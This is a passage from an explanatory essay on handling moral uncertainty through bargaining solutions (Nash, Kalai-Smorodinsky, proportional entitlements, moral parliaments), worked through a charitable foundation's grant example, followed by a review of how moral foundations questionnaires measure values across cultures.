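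In the grant case, the best possible gains are 10 for View 1 and 40 for View 2. Suppose a lottery picks the nets with probability *q* and nurse training otherwise. View 1 then gets 0.7(1 − *q*) of its best gain, and View 2 gets 0.425 + 0.575*q* of its best gain. These fractions are equal when *q* is about 0.22, so the solution is a 78% chance of nurse training and a 22% chance of the nets, which gives both views 55% of their best gain. Maximin selected the same lottery, because scaling both views from 0 to 1 turns their gains into fractions of their best gain.

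The calculation ignores the weights, so it should be compared with Nash's equal-weight solution, in which the nets had a 13% chance. If we included the weights by requiring fractions in the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, the nets' chance would be 4%. That is close to the weighted Nash solution, which is to choose nurse training outright.

The replacement axiom is monotonicity. Suppose the possible agreements improve for one party, so that it could get at least as much as before at every level of gain for the other, while the other's best possible gain stays the same. Monotonicity requires that the first party not end up with less. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, explains that among solutions meeting the conditions the two share, only Nash's satisfies independence and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity.

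The weighted Nash solution can violate monotonicity in the grant case. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, offers another training programme, worth 9 on View 1 and 16.5 on View 2. All the old possibilities remain, and View 1's best possible gain is still 10. But the weighted Nash solution switches from nurse training to D, so View 2's gain falls from 17 to 16.5 because the foundation received a better set of applications. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it would rise from about 22 to about 24.

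The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has a matching fault. Suppose that D never applies and the shelter withdraws, while the disagreement point stays the same. The solution had given the shelter no chance of the money, but the shelter's withdrawal lowers the most View 1 can gain from 10 to 7. Giving both views the same fraction of their maximum gains now requires a 37% chance of the nets, up from 22%. Nash's solution does not change, whether the weights are equal or 0.6 and 0.4.

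Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Luce and Raiffa's point about aspirations has roughly as much merit for moral views as for people. They find a weaker form of independence more compelling, which covers only the removal of options that no one has a reason to choose. In their example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and divides his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has three serious applications and a fourth that proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals in the hope of learning about migraine. At least one of the serious applications is better than the fourth on both views, so the fourth should not affect how he chooses among the other three.

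Rescaling by range or variance over all four applications fails this test. The rat experiments are so bad on the all-animals view that they widen its range from 10 to 70, so rescaling by range shrinks that view's differences between the serious applications to a seventh of their former size. The Nash solution passes if the disagreement point depends only on options on the Pareto frontier, but fails if it includes the worst result from any application. Expected choiceworthiness would also pass if rescaling used only the frontier options, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the two approaches roughly equal on this test.

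## What each view gets without agreement

Nurse training was the Nash solution to the grant case because we measured both views' gains from zero. A different disagreement point can change the solution, even with the same rule and weights.

Suppose that unless the foundation agrees on something else, it will renew last year's grant to a local youth club, which is worth 6 on View 1 and 0 on View 2. Nurse training now gains only 1 on View 1, but still 17 on View 2. If a lottery funds the shelter with probability *a* and nurse training otherwise, the gains are 1 + 3*a* on View 1 and 17(1 − *a*) on View 2. The weighted product is highest when 1.8/(1 + 3*a*) = 0.4/(1 − *a*), so *a* is 7/15. The solution is a 7/15 chance of the shelter and an 8/15 chance of nurse training, worth 8.4 on View 1 and about 9.1 on View 2. When gains were measured from zero, the solution was worth 7 on View 1 and 17 on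 View 2.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that an agreement is a contender only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every view, and that a party with little to gain from agreement is in a stronger bargaining position. With the youth club as the disagreement point, the bed nets are ruled out because they are worth less than 6 on View 1. View 1's supporters can also hold out for a chance of the shelter, since they would lose little if the talks failed.

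The foundation's members could try to predict what would happen without agreement. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), everyone falls back on their outside options if agreement fails, and the members might likewise resign and give their own money elsewhere. The trustee has nothing to predict, because her two views are hypotheses and have no outside options. She chooses a disagreement point instead, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would judge her choice by whether bargaining from it gives a satisfactory theory of how to act under moral uncertainty.

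### Four possible defaults

The point we used first combines each view's worst outcome. It is easy to calculate because it depends only on the options, although nothing the foundation can do is worth 0 on both views. But an option nobody would choose can move the point, as with the rat experiments in Abdullah's grant programme, unless we leave out options that are not on the Pareto frontier. Suppose we leave them in, and a fourth applicant wants to turn the town library into offices for an overseas charity, which is worth −30 on View 1 and 5 on View 2. Nurse training is better on both views, so nobody would fund the offices. But including them lowers View 1's worst outcome from 0 to −30, and the Nash solution switches from nurse training to the nets. Measured from the new point, moving the money from the nurses to the nets reduces View 1's gain by only about a fifth, from 37 to 30, while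 View 2's gain more than doubles.

Another candidate default is the random dictator, worth 6 on View 1 and 16 on View 2. Nurse training is then a gain of 1 on each. If we add a chance *c* of the nets, the gains become 1 − 7*c* and 1 + 23*c*. The weighted product is highest when *c* is 5/161, so the solution is about a 97% chance of nurse training and a 3% chance of the nets. This default leaves little to bargain over, because in a lottery with nurse training, the nets can have at most a 1/7 chance before View 1 does worse than under the random dictator, and the shelter can have at most a 1/17 chance before View 2 does. The random dictator is also not fully defined when a view ranks two options equal first, since its "dictator" could pick either and the difference may be large on the other view.

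The foundation could also leave the money in the bank. If this default is worth −20 on both views, the solution is a 42% chance of nurse training and a 58% chance of the nets. If it is worth −40 on both, the solution is the nets with certainty. The further the default lies below all the options, the more closely the Nash product follows a weighted sum, because a logarithm is almost a straight line over a short stretch far from zero. The rule then in effect weights the views so that falling to the default is equally bad on both. If the default were worth −40 on View 1 but −400 on View 2, a unit on View 2 would count for roughly a tenth of a unit on View 1, and the solution would be the shelter. A trustee who chooses bargaining to avoid comparing units may therefore still end up with a comparison, set by how bad the default is on each view.

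The last candidate is the status quo, such as renewing the youth club's grant. The foundation has more reason to use it than the trustee does, because the foundation's members may have signed a charter that specifies what happens in a deadlock. If the trustee is unsure whether community comes first, last year's grant gives her no reason to favour the view that it does.

| Disagreement point | Value on View 1 | Value on View 2 | Nash solution |
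|---|---|---|---|
| Each view's worst outcome | 0 | 0 | Nurse training |
| Status quo (youth club) | 6 | 0 | 7/15 shelter, 8/15 nurse training |
| Random dictator | 6 | 16 | 97% nurse training, 3% nets |
| Doing nothing | −20 | −20 | 42% nurse training, 58% nets |

Nurse training wins outright whenever its gain on View 2 is between about 2.2 and 3.8 times its gain on View 1. When gains are measured from zero, the ratio is 17 to 7, or about 2.4, which is near the low end of that range.

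If nurse training is withdrawn, only the shelter and the nets remain. When the disagreement point was each view's worst outcome, the Nash solution was the random dictator's 60/40 lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt generalize this result to any disagreement point that leaves room for agreement. On a graph of the two views' values, we draw a line through both options and extend it in both directions. We keep the part of the line that is at least as good as the disagreement point on both views, and imagine a random dictator choosing between its two ends. The Nash solution is the available lottery closest to the expected result of that choice.

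With the youth club as the default, a lottery is acceptable on View 1 only if it gives the shelter a probability of at least 0.6. The line therefore runs from 0.6 to 1, and the solution is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, up from 0.6 before. If the default were instead worth −20 on View 1 and 0 on View 2, the line would extend to a "probability" of −2, and the calculation would give 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2. Since a probability can't be negative, the closest possible lottery gives the shelter no chance, and the nets win for certain even though View 1 has the greater weight. If the default is bad enough on View 1, the nets can win even when View 2 is very unlikely.

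### The Moral Parliament Tool

The *Moral Parliament Tool* describes a tool that the research organisation Rethink Priorities built for donors who are unsure which moral view is right. The user selects some worldviews, which include attitudes to risk as well as moral theories, and gives each one delegates in proportion to her credence in it. She then picks from 19 imaginary charitable projects and chooses a rule for dividing a budget among them. Under Moral Marketplace, each worldview's delegates get a share of the budget and spend it as they like. Nash Bargaining uses that result as the disagreement point, the default if the worldviews don't agree, and looks for a change that benefits every worldview.

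Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* gives two reasons for this default. The default is realistic for groups whose members can spend money before reaching agreement, and it makes bargaining easier to tell apart from other methods. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it suits individuals less well.

The results were very sensitive to the default. With the chosen default, bargains happen only "somewhat rarely". One test used nine projects and a parliament modelled on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who look for the most effective ways of doing good. Moral Marketplace and Nash Bargaining behaved very similarly.

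Bargains are rare because few projects are good enough by both sides' standards. Suppose two donors have $100 each, and neither sees any value in the other's favourite project. They will pool their money for a third project only if each thinks a dollar does more than half as much good there as in her favourite. With unequal budgets, each side's threshold is its share of the money. In the grant case, a compromise must be at least 60% of the way from worst to best on View 1 and 40% of the way on View 2. Nurse training passes narrowly, at 70% and 42.5%. Worldviews that give priority to animals, to people alive today or to future generations are less likely to have such a project in common.

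A neutral zero would make more compromises possible, but many delegates would then do better by taking their own share of the budget. The tool also leaves out some deals that might be common in practice. For example, delegates especially worried about disasters could give up money now in return for more if a disaster became likely. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues adapt the tool to health budgets and keep both Moral Marketplace and Nash Bargaining.

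### Giving each view its own share

By default, the tool treats each moral view as the owner of part of the budget, which we can call the view's entitlement. Kaczmarek and colleagues motivate the idea with a case called Torn Up, in which Jane wants to give away her fortune. On one moral theory she should spend it on deworming pills for distant children, and on another she should give it to local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences in the two theories, and they note that some large donors already do something similar.

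Maximising expected choiceworthiness hardly ever recommends splitting a donation between charities. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming and 40% in one that favours another charity, and each theory makes a dollar for its favoured charity five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for the other. If the theories' units are comparable and she gives *d*% of her money to deworming and the rest to the other charity, the expected choiceworthiness is 260 + 0.8*d*. This is highest when *d* is 100, so deworming should get everything.

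Nash bargaining from the worst outcomes or from the random dictator point gives a 60/40 split if every extra dollar counts the same on each theory. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (Lloyd 2022) shows that this result doesn't hold otherwise. In its example, a donor has 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If a fraction *h* of the money goes to health, the value of the split is √*h* on the first view and 1 − *h* on the second. The first view is risk-averse, since giving health 36% of the money for certain is as good on that view as a 60% chance of giving it everything. The weighted Nash solution gives health only about 50% of the money from the random dictator point and about 43% from the worst outcomes. Lloyd sees no reason why a view's attitude to risk should cost its favoured charity money.

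Under Lloyd's approach, the 60/40 split is the disagreement point. Any other division would give less to one of the two causes, so the two sides have no deal to make, and the split stays at 60/40 whether or not the views are risk-averse.

Lloyd defends entitlements by comparing the uncertain donor with an economy. If she had unlimited money, she could fully fund both causes and her uncertainty would not matter. Because money is scarce, she needs a way to settle competing claims on it, and property rights with free trade are a familiar one. He imagines an agent for each moral theory who owns a share of the donor's resources, is certain the theory is true, and can make contracts with the other agents.

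The resources can include time. Another of Lloyd's characters, Kathleen, has to decide about her career and her donations. One view says the world most needs people like her to do climate research, and the other says it most needs them to donate to global health. The agent for the first view can use its share of Kathleen's money to buy some of her working hours from the agent for the second. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence in the first view alone would suggest, but gives all the money she can spare to global health.

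Agents can also trade across decisions. Lloyd describes someone with equal credence in two theories who has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. The first decision matters more on one theory, and the second matters more on the other. If the agents divide each budget equally, the result is worth 750 on both theories. If each agent instead controls the whole budget for the decision that matters more on her theory, the result is worth 1,100 on both. When the person's credences change, Lloyd recalculates the agents' contracts as if the person had always held the new credences, so that views the person has given up are no longer binding.

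*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) describes a looser version called internal bargaining. In one case, a diner has 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is permissible. Eating 60% of a normal portion would be a poor compromise, because it would still be seriously wrong on the first view. Plant suggests that she eat a salad today and that the sub-agent for the other view ask for something later, such as more charity work.

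Plant doesn't specify a disagreement point. He considers whether the sub-agent with more resources could overpower the other, which with two views would amount to My Favourite Theory. He expects this to be rare, since the loser could refuse to cooperate in later decisions. That is plausible for people who keep meeting, but for imaginary sub-agents it depends on which decisions we imagine them bargaining over.

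Proportional shares also limit how much morality can demand. Plant thinks that someone with 10% credence in Singer's view about giving to the poor should give away about 10% of her income, or perhaps a little more. Kaczmarek and colleagues are more permissive. If the rest of her credence is in a view on which giving is optional, that view's representative has no preference about how its share is used, so she may give away everything or only the part that belongs to Singer's view.

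### When separate shares work against each other

Proportional giving can be absurd when projects interfere with each other. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' case Procreation, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. She could pay for fertility treatment, which would lead to two more births, or for contraception, which would prevent two. If she gives half of her money to each, the effects cancel out. On both theories, spending the money on bed nets would be better than this split, although bed nets are not the best option on either.

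The two representatives need a binding contract, because merely knowing each other's plans would not help. Whatever the anti-natalist does, the utilitarian does better by her own standard if she funds fertility treatment, and the anti-natalist likewise does better by funding contraception, whatever the utilitarian does. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares of the money for fertility, contraception and malaria, the outcome is worth 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on total utilitarianism and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on anti-natalism. The disagreement point, with half for fertility and half for contraception, is worth 0 on both. The Nash product is therefore 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)². It is highest when all the money goes to malaria, which is worth 3 on both theories.

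The same reasoning applies to cases like Susan's, in which one option is nearly the best on every view. In Lloyd's version, a decision-maker with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend on three goods. A unit of the first good is worth 10 on one theory and −10 on the other, a unit of the second is the reverse, and a unit of the third is worth 9 on both. If the agents act separately, they buy 50 units of each of the first two goods, for a total of 0 on each theory. If they agree to buy only the third good, the total is 900 on each.

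Lloyd uses this case to ask whether the agents would pay to learn which theory is true. Plant had worried that a sub-agent who expected to lose credence would oppose any further study of ethics. But Lloyd's agents are certain of their own theories, so each expects an infallible oracle to agree with her and give her all 100 units, worth 1,000 minus the oracle's fee. Both agents therefore want to consult the oracle if the fee is less than 100, which is also the most that someone maximising expected choiceworthiness would pay. This result depends on the agents' overconfidence, and it doesn't guarantee that they would agree to a philosophy course, which might leave the decision-maker with more credence in the wrong theory.

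### Choices that cannot be divided

Giving each view a share of the budget doesn't help when the options are all or nothing. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with a flood that threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Using all the bricks to block one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Splitting the bricks between the shafts kills them all, and blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. The decision-maker has equal credence in two views. On one, a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and on the other it counts a quarter as much.

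Their first solution, which Lloyd had also proposed, gives each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share. The winner decides what to do, and each ticket's chance of winning equals the person's credence in that representative's view. Before the draw, the representatives can make contracts about what they will do if they win. Without a contract, there is an even chance of saving the giraffes or the canaries, which is worth 15 on the first view and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 16 and 8, so both representatives agree to do that if they win.

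Sometimes no contract is possible. In a variant of the trolley problem, the decision-maker has 10% credence in a view on which she should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence in a view that forbids it. The lottery then leaves a 10% chance that she will push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this result. One finds it plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

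They therefore offer a second solution, in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery would take place, but the decision-maker then chooses the option with the highest resulting probability, so she doesn't push George. They argue that a theory of this kind should recommend a definite action. But where no contract is possible, this rule ignores the stakes, just as My Favourite Option does. If the foundation considered the choice of caterer on its own, it would hire the local firm, although the choice hardly matters on View 1. A contract covering both the caterer and the grant might prevent this.

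Since the foundation's grant is undivided, each view would have a lottery ticket, and the disagreement point would be the 6 and 16 from the random dictator procedure. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash product with equal exponents because the credences already set the entitlements. This gives a 95% chance of nurse training and a 5% chance of the nets. Under their second solution, nurse training gets the money.

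Lloyd uses a different bargaining rule because some moral views do not rank lotteries by expected value. He considers only the outcomes that are Pareto optimal and at least as good as the disagreement point for every agent. An agent's satisfaction with an outcome is the fraction of these outcomes, including that one, that she likes no more than it. His rule, Position Maximin, selects the outcome for which the least satisfied agent is most satisfied. If one agent ranks three such outcomes X, Y, Z, another ranks them Z, Y, X, and a third ranks them Y, X, Z, the lowest satisfaction is 1/3 for X and Z but 2/3 for Y, so the rule selects Y. In the grant case, if we measure the range of possible deals by their probabilities, Position Maximin gives the nets about a 4% chance. The choice between these bargaining rules makes little difference here because the entitlements have already excluded most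 alternatives.

### Why should credence determine the shares?

A natural objection is that this approach assumes proportional shares when it ought to derive them. If we want to justify proportional giving, it seems too easy to start by dividing the money in proportion to credence. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, by contrast, credences are exponents in the Nash product, and any division of the money results from the bargaining.

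Lloyd replies that the shares follow from the comparison with a market. Each theory's agent starts with her fair share, just as people enter a market already owning something. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the same point, and contrast their approach with Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's, which treats the disagreement point as something to adjust until the theory gives good results. Giving a view with 80% credence 80% of the money is also more intuitive than giving it 80% of the bargaining power.

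The market comparison explains why each agent should own something, but not why credence should determine how much. Markets can start from any distribution of property, and people who favour them still disagree about which distributions are fair. The foundation's members have a better reason for proportional shares. If they all paid in the same amount, 60% of the money came from people who hold View 1, and those people have a claim to a say over it whatever the right theory of moral uncertainty is. The trustee can't give this reason, because nobody paid in money on behalf of the hypothesis she thinks is 40% likely. In her case, the argument depends mainly on the intuition about Torn Up, and anyone who would rather give all of Jane's money to deworming can reasonably reject it.

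Lloyd also tries to weaken the rival argument from uncertainty about facts. Someone who bets on a die many times will almost certainly do best by maximising expected value, because good and bad luck average out. Moral uncertainty does not average out, since a theory that is wrong about a choice today will be wrong about the same choice tomorrow. But some uncertainty about facts does not average out either. If a doctor is unsure whether a drug works at all, prescribing it to more patients does not average out her uncertainty, and few people would conclude that she should give it to a share of patients proportional to her credence that it works.

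Another drawback of entitlements is that they don't reflect how much is at stake on one view compared with another. If the trustee moved her credence from View 2 to a version with the same structure but a hundred times as much at stake, its share would still be 40%. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks such comparisons are impossible. He rejects even the apparently easy comparison between the two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over animals, arguing that a human life could just as well matter more on the humans-only version, where nothing else competes with it. If he is wrong and View 2 does have far more at stake, the fixed shares leave out information that the trustee has good reason to use.

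## Moral foundations as a measure of what people value

Every rule so far uses numbers for View 1 and View 2 that we invented. To find out what its members value, the charitable foundation would have to ask them. Psychologists have run hundreds of studies with questionnaires based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral judgements by the basic concerns behind them.

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004 to explain why moral codes vary so much between cultures and yet keep returning to similar themes. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, give the example of Brahmins in India who thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Few people in the West would object to either act, but the idea that some acts defile a person is familiar there too. Haidt and Joseph drew on evolutionary psychology,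 cultural psychology and anthropology to pick five such concerns, or foundations:

- Care: avoiding harm to others and relieving their suffering
- Fairness: treating people justly and not cheating them
- Loyalty: standing by one's own group
- Authority: respecting legitimate leaders and traditions
- Purity, also called sanctity: avoiding physical and spiritual contamination

Psychologists often call care and fairness "individualising", because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding", because they hold groups together.

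Moral foundations theory describes how people make moral judgements, but it can't establish whether those judgements are correct. For example, if most people in a country condemn sex before marriage, the theory can explain this as a concern for purity. Anyone who uses moral foundations scores to make a decision therefore has to add a moral claim, such as that people's values deserve some influence whether or not they are correct.

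The founders never claimed that their list was complete. To qualify as a foundation, a concern should be common when people judge others' behaviour, provoke quick emotional reactions, appear in many cultures, show signs of being partly innate and have a plausible evolutionary explanation. In 2012 Ravi Iyer and his co-authors proposed a sixth foundation, liberty, a concern about being dominated or coerced. *The Moral Foundations of Vaccine Passports* measures it with nine extra questions, but Atari and colleagues still count it only as a candidate, along with honour, honesty and ownership. They split fairness into equality, a concern for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, a concern that people get what they deserve for their effort or contribution.

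### From answers to a profile

The original questionnaire has two halves. In the first, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether someone suffered emotionally (care) or conformed to the traditions of society (authority). In the second, they rate how much they agree with statements, such as that being a team player matters more than expressing oneself (loyalty). Each foundation has six questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Someone who answers 5, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 3 to the care questions scores 24 out of 30, an average of 4.

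Doing this for all five foundations gives five numbers, which form the person's foundation profile. *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) reports that politically moderate Americans score 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. On the scale from 0 to 5, these are about 3.4, 3.4, 2.7, 2.8 and 2.1.

Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire for their revised theory. They dropped the relevance ratings, which had made the scores less consistent, and started with 116 statements. They tested these in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China, then gave the best 50 to 3,902 people in 19 other countries. They kept 36, six for each foundation. People rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). A final study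 of 1,410 people, most of them American, added Canada and brought the number of populations to 25.

| Foundation | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Care | "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue." |
| Equality | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
| Proportionality | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
| Loyalty | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." |
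| Authority | "We all need to learn from our elders." |
| Purity | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

Equality and proportionality, the two parts of fairness, were only weakly related. The correlation between them averaged 0.21 across the 19 countries, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that they rise together exactly. A single fairness score could therefore give the same number to people who want opposite policies on pay.

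None of the care statements mentions distance, so supporters of View 1 and View 2 could agree with all of them to the same degree. The loyalty statements might separate the two groups, but someone can love her own community and still think a stranger's life matters as much as a neighbour's.

### Politics, religion and culture

The best-known finding is that American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and much lower on loyalty, authority and purity. The human samples used for comparison in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) include 1,613 visitors to a research website, 7,226 American students and 478 South Korean students. None of these was a random sample of a population.

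Atari and colleagues chose their 19 national samples to match each country's mix of ages, sexes and political leanings. They asked participants to place themselves on a ten-point political scale from left to right. With the other scores held constant, people placed themselves 0.57 points further left for each extra point on equality and 0.25 points further left for each extra point on care. They placed themselves further right for each extra point on authority (0.55 points), proportionality (0.30), loyalty (0.24) and purity (0.13). These differences are modest. Someone who scored two points higher on authority than another person with the same other scores would, on average, be about one point further right.

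Differences between countries can be larger. The average purity score was 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland, a gap of about two standard deviations. Purity scores also rose with an index of cultural distance from the United States, the researchers' standard for a Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") society. The correlation was 0.43 for purity, 0.25 for loyalty and between 0.15 and 0.18 for the other four foundations. Religious affiliation was even more strongly related to purity, accounting for 46% of the variation in purity scores but only 8% of the variation in care scores. The average purity score was 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people with no religion.

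The division into individualising and binding foundations was not well supported outside the West. The scores formed two clusters in only three of the 19 countries. Care and equality clustered together in Ireland and New Zealand, as they do in the United States, but in Peru equality clustered with purity.

### Does one person's 4 equal another's?

*The Moral Foundations of Vaccine Passports* numbers the answers to the original questionnaire from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, so a 4 there corresponds to a 3 in most other studies. This difference is easy to correct for, but it is much harder to correct for people using the same scale in different ways.

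In the 19-country study, Egypt had the highest average on five of the six foundations and Japan had the lowest on five. Egyptians may feel more strongly about nearly every moral concern, or Japanese respondents may be more reluctant to say that a statement describes them extremely well. We can remove any general tendency to give high or low answers by subtracting each country's average over all six foundations, which is 4.18 for Egypt and 2.73 for Japan, from its score on each one.

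| | Care | Care, relative to own average | Purity | Purity, relative to own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | +0.20 | 4.19 | +0.01 |
| Japan | 3.03 | +0.30 | 2.63 | −0.10 |

Once the average is subtracted, Japan scores higher than Egypt on care, and the gap in purity shrinks from 1.56 to 0.11. If Egyptians have stronger moral concerns all round, the correction has removed a true difference. We can't tell from the answers whether they do or are just more inclined to agree with statements, because agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises a score. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, found signs of the same difficulty in the original questionnaire. In studies of 11,496 people, the model that fitted the answers included a general factor, which may reflect a habit of agreeing regardless of the question. Comparing units between moral views raises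 the same problem, and subtracting the average is another way of rescaling them.

Psychologists test whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups. Roughly, two people with the same underlying concern should give the same answer to each question, whatever group they belong to. Iurino and Saucier tried a short form of the original questionnaire in 27 countries and concluded that it did not support comparisons between countries. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz reached the opposite conclusion with 30 societies in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019). Atari and colleagues object that that study sorted the societies into just two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD.

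The developers' own test of the new questionnaire tolerates some differences between countries. A foundation passed if the typical answer to a question, among people with the same underlying concern, departed from the common pattern in no more than 25% of cases. The figure was 5.3% for care and 24.6% for loyalty, but 39.5% for purity. Purity, the foundation on which countries seem to differ most, is therefore also the least safe to compare across them. Its most problematic statement was that the body is like a temple, with something sacred inside. Passing the test would not rule out a general habit of agreeing, because a habit that raised every answer by the same amount would look the same as a stronger concern.

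The form of the question matters too. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that the five-foundation model fitted much better when they treated relevance ratings and agreement ratings as different kinds of answer. This also changed how the foundations correlated with people's other attributes.

### Ratings and trade-offs

Suppose a member's average is 4 for care and 2 for purity. Because the scale has no true zero, this does not mean that care matters twice as much to her. The steps between answers may also be unequal. Taking an average assumes that "moderately describes me" lies halfway between "slightly" and "fairly well", but nothing shows that it does.

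People rate each statement separately and give nothing up by agreeing, so one member could score 5 on everything. In one of Atari and colleagues' samples, people with higher equality scores also tended to support distributing rewards by merit (a correlation of 0.42). The two principles conflict whenever some people contribute more than others, and the ratings don't show which one these people would sacrifice. A charity's trustees need to know this because they can't fund everything their members approve of.

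Graham and his co-authors acknowledged in 2009 that relevance ratings may not match how people actually make moral judgements. The second half of their questionnaire was meant to address this with particular cases, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* objects that its statements are mostly general principles too. When people compare concrete wrongs, the political divisions largely disappear. A second questionnaire, which *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* examines in Dutch translation, comes closer to measuring trade-offs because respondents say how much money they would want for breaking various moral rules. But a price is an indirect guide to how someone would trade care against loyalty, particularly if that person is rich.

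The scores do predict other things about people. Purity scores correlated at 0.72 with religiosity, and equality scores at 0.56 with support for redistributing income. Averaged over 30 other psychological measures, the new questionnaire accounted for 37% of the variation between people, compared with 30% for the old one. But these measures were also self-reports, so they don't show how people act when a choice requires a sacrifice. Abdulhai and colleagues compared profiles with choices in GPT-3, an early language model. When they prompted it to put care first, it gave 39% less to a children's charity than when they prompted it to put loyalty first. This shows that a high score for care needn't go with generosity, though it isn't evidence about human donors.

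### Fewer foundations, or different ones

The psychologist Kurt Gray argues that all moral judgement is about harm. On his account, someone who condemns an impure but apparently harmless act believes that it hurts somebody, perhaps the person who does it or society. If he is right, liberals and conservatives share a basic concern about harm but disagree about what causes it.

Atari and colleagues reply that Gray's theory is simpler but gives no reason why humans should have only one kind of morality, and that its supporters developed it in WEIRD populations. They also point out that the foundations cluster differently across cultures. This last argument is not decisive, because Gray could say that cultures have different beliefs about harm. The dispute matters for combining moral views because, if Gray is right, two members who disagree about chastity may really disagree about its consequences,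 which evidence could in principle settle. If they have different basic concerns, they may still need a compromise after they agree on all the facts.

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry accepts that morality has several parts but derives them from problems of cooperation. He lists seven: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. Unlike Haidt's original list, Curry's has separate entries for family and property and leaves out purity. Defenders of moral foundations theory can answer that they have always welcomed additions, and ownership is already a candidate. Zakharin and Bates's results suggest another, since loyalty to clan and loyalty to country were distinct in their data. But if the list can keep growing, the number of foundations in a profile depends partly on when researchers stopped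 adding them, and so does the result of any rule that gives each foundation equal weight.

### Foundations as changes in payoffs

*The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations* (Avataneo, Norman and Persico, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study the number of moral foundations. In the model, randomly matched pairs of people play a game in which each either cooperates or defects. The payoffs are in fitness, meaning reproductive success. A moral foundation adds a bonus to some of a player's payoffs, and the player chooses based on the total.

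In one example, the two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 1. Some of the definitions refer to the "Kantian action", the action that gives the best result when both players take it, which in this example is cooperation.

| Foundation | Adds a bonus to the choice that... | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
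|---|---|---|---|
| Care | leaves the other player best off | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Fairness | makes the payoffs most equal | Cooperate | Defect |
| Loyalty | helps a player who takes the Kantian action and hurts one who doesn't | Cooperate | Defect |
| Authority | puts one furthest ahead of the other player | Defect | Defect |
| Sanctity | is the Kantian action | Cooperate | Cooperate |

The size of the bonuses also matters. Suppose Care adds 1 to the value of cooperating when the other player cooperates and 4 when the other player defects. Cooperating is then worth 3 in both cases and defecting is worth 1 or 0, so the player always cooperates. If the bonuses are 2 and 0 instead, the player cooperates only when she thinks the other player is likely enough to cooperate too.

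Preferences are evolutionarily stable if the people who have them are at least as fit as any small group of newcomers with different preferences. The basic model assumes that players can observe each other's preferences. In almost every game that has stable preferences, a player with those preferences either favours cooperating whatever the other player does, or favours cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors.

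Sanctity pushes preferences towards the first form and Fairness towards the second, so the two are enough to produce almost all stable preferences. Care and Loyalty are also enough, although the form each one favours can change with the payoffs. For example, if both players get 1.5 instead of 0 when they both defect, a defector is better off when the other player defects too, so Care rewards defecting against a defector and Loyalty rewards cooperating. Avataneo and colleagues prove that any sufficient set of foundations must contain one of these two pairs, neither of which includes Authority. Each pair has one individualising and one binding foundation, which fits the view of some psychologists that people's answers vary along only two main dimensions.

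They also find a limit on how strong a moral motive can be. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player and defecting against a cooperator is worth 5, the bonus for cooperating with a cooperator must be exactly 2. If it were smaller, people with the stable morality would defect against each other. If it were larger, they would also cooperate with newcomers who sometimes defect, and those newcomers would do better than people with the stable morality.

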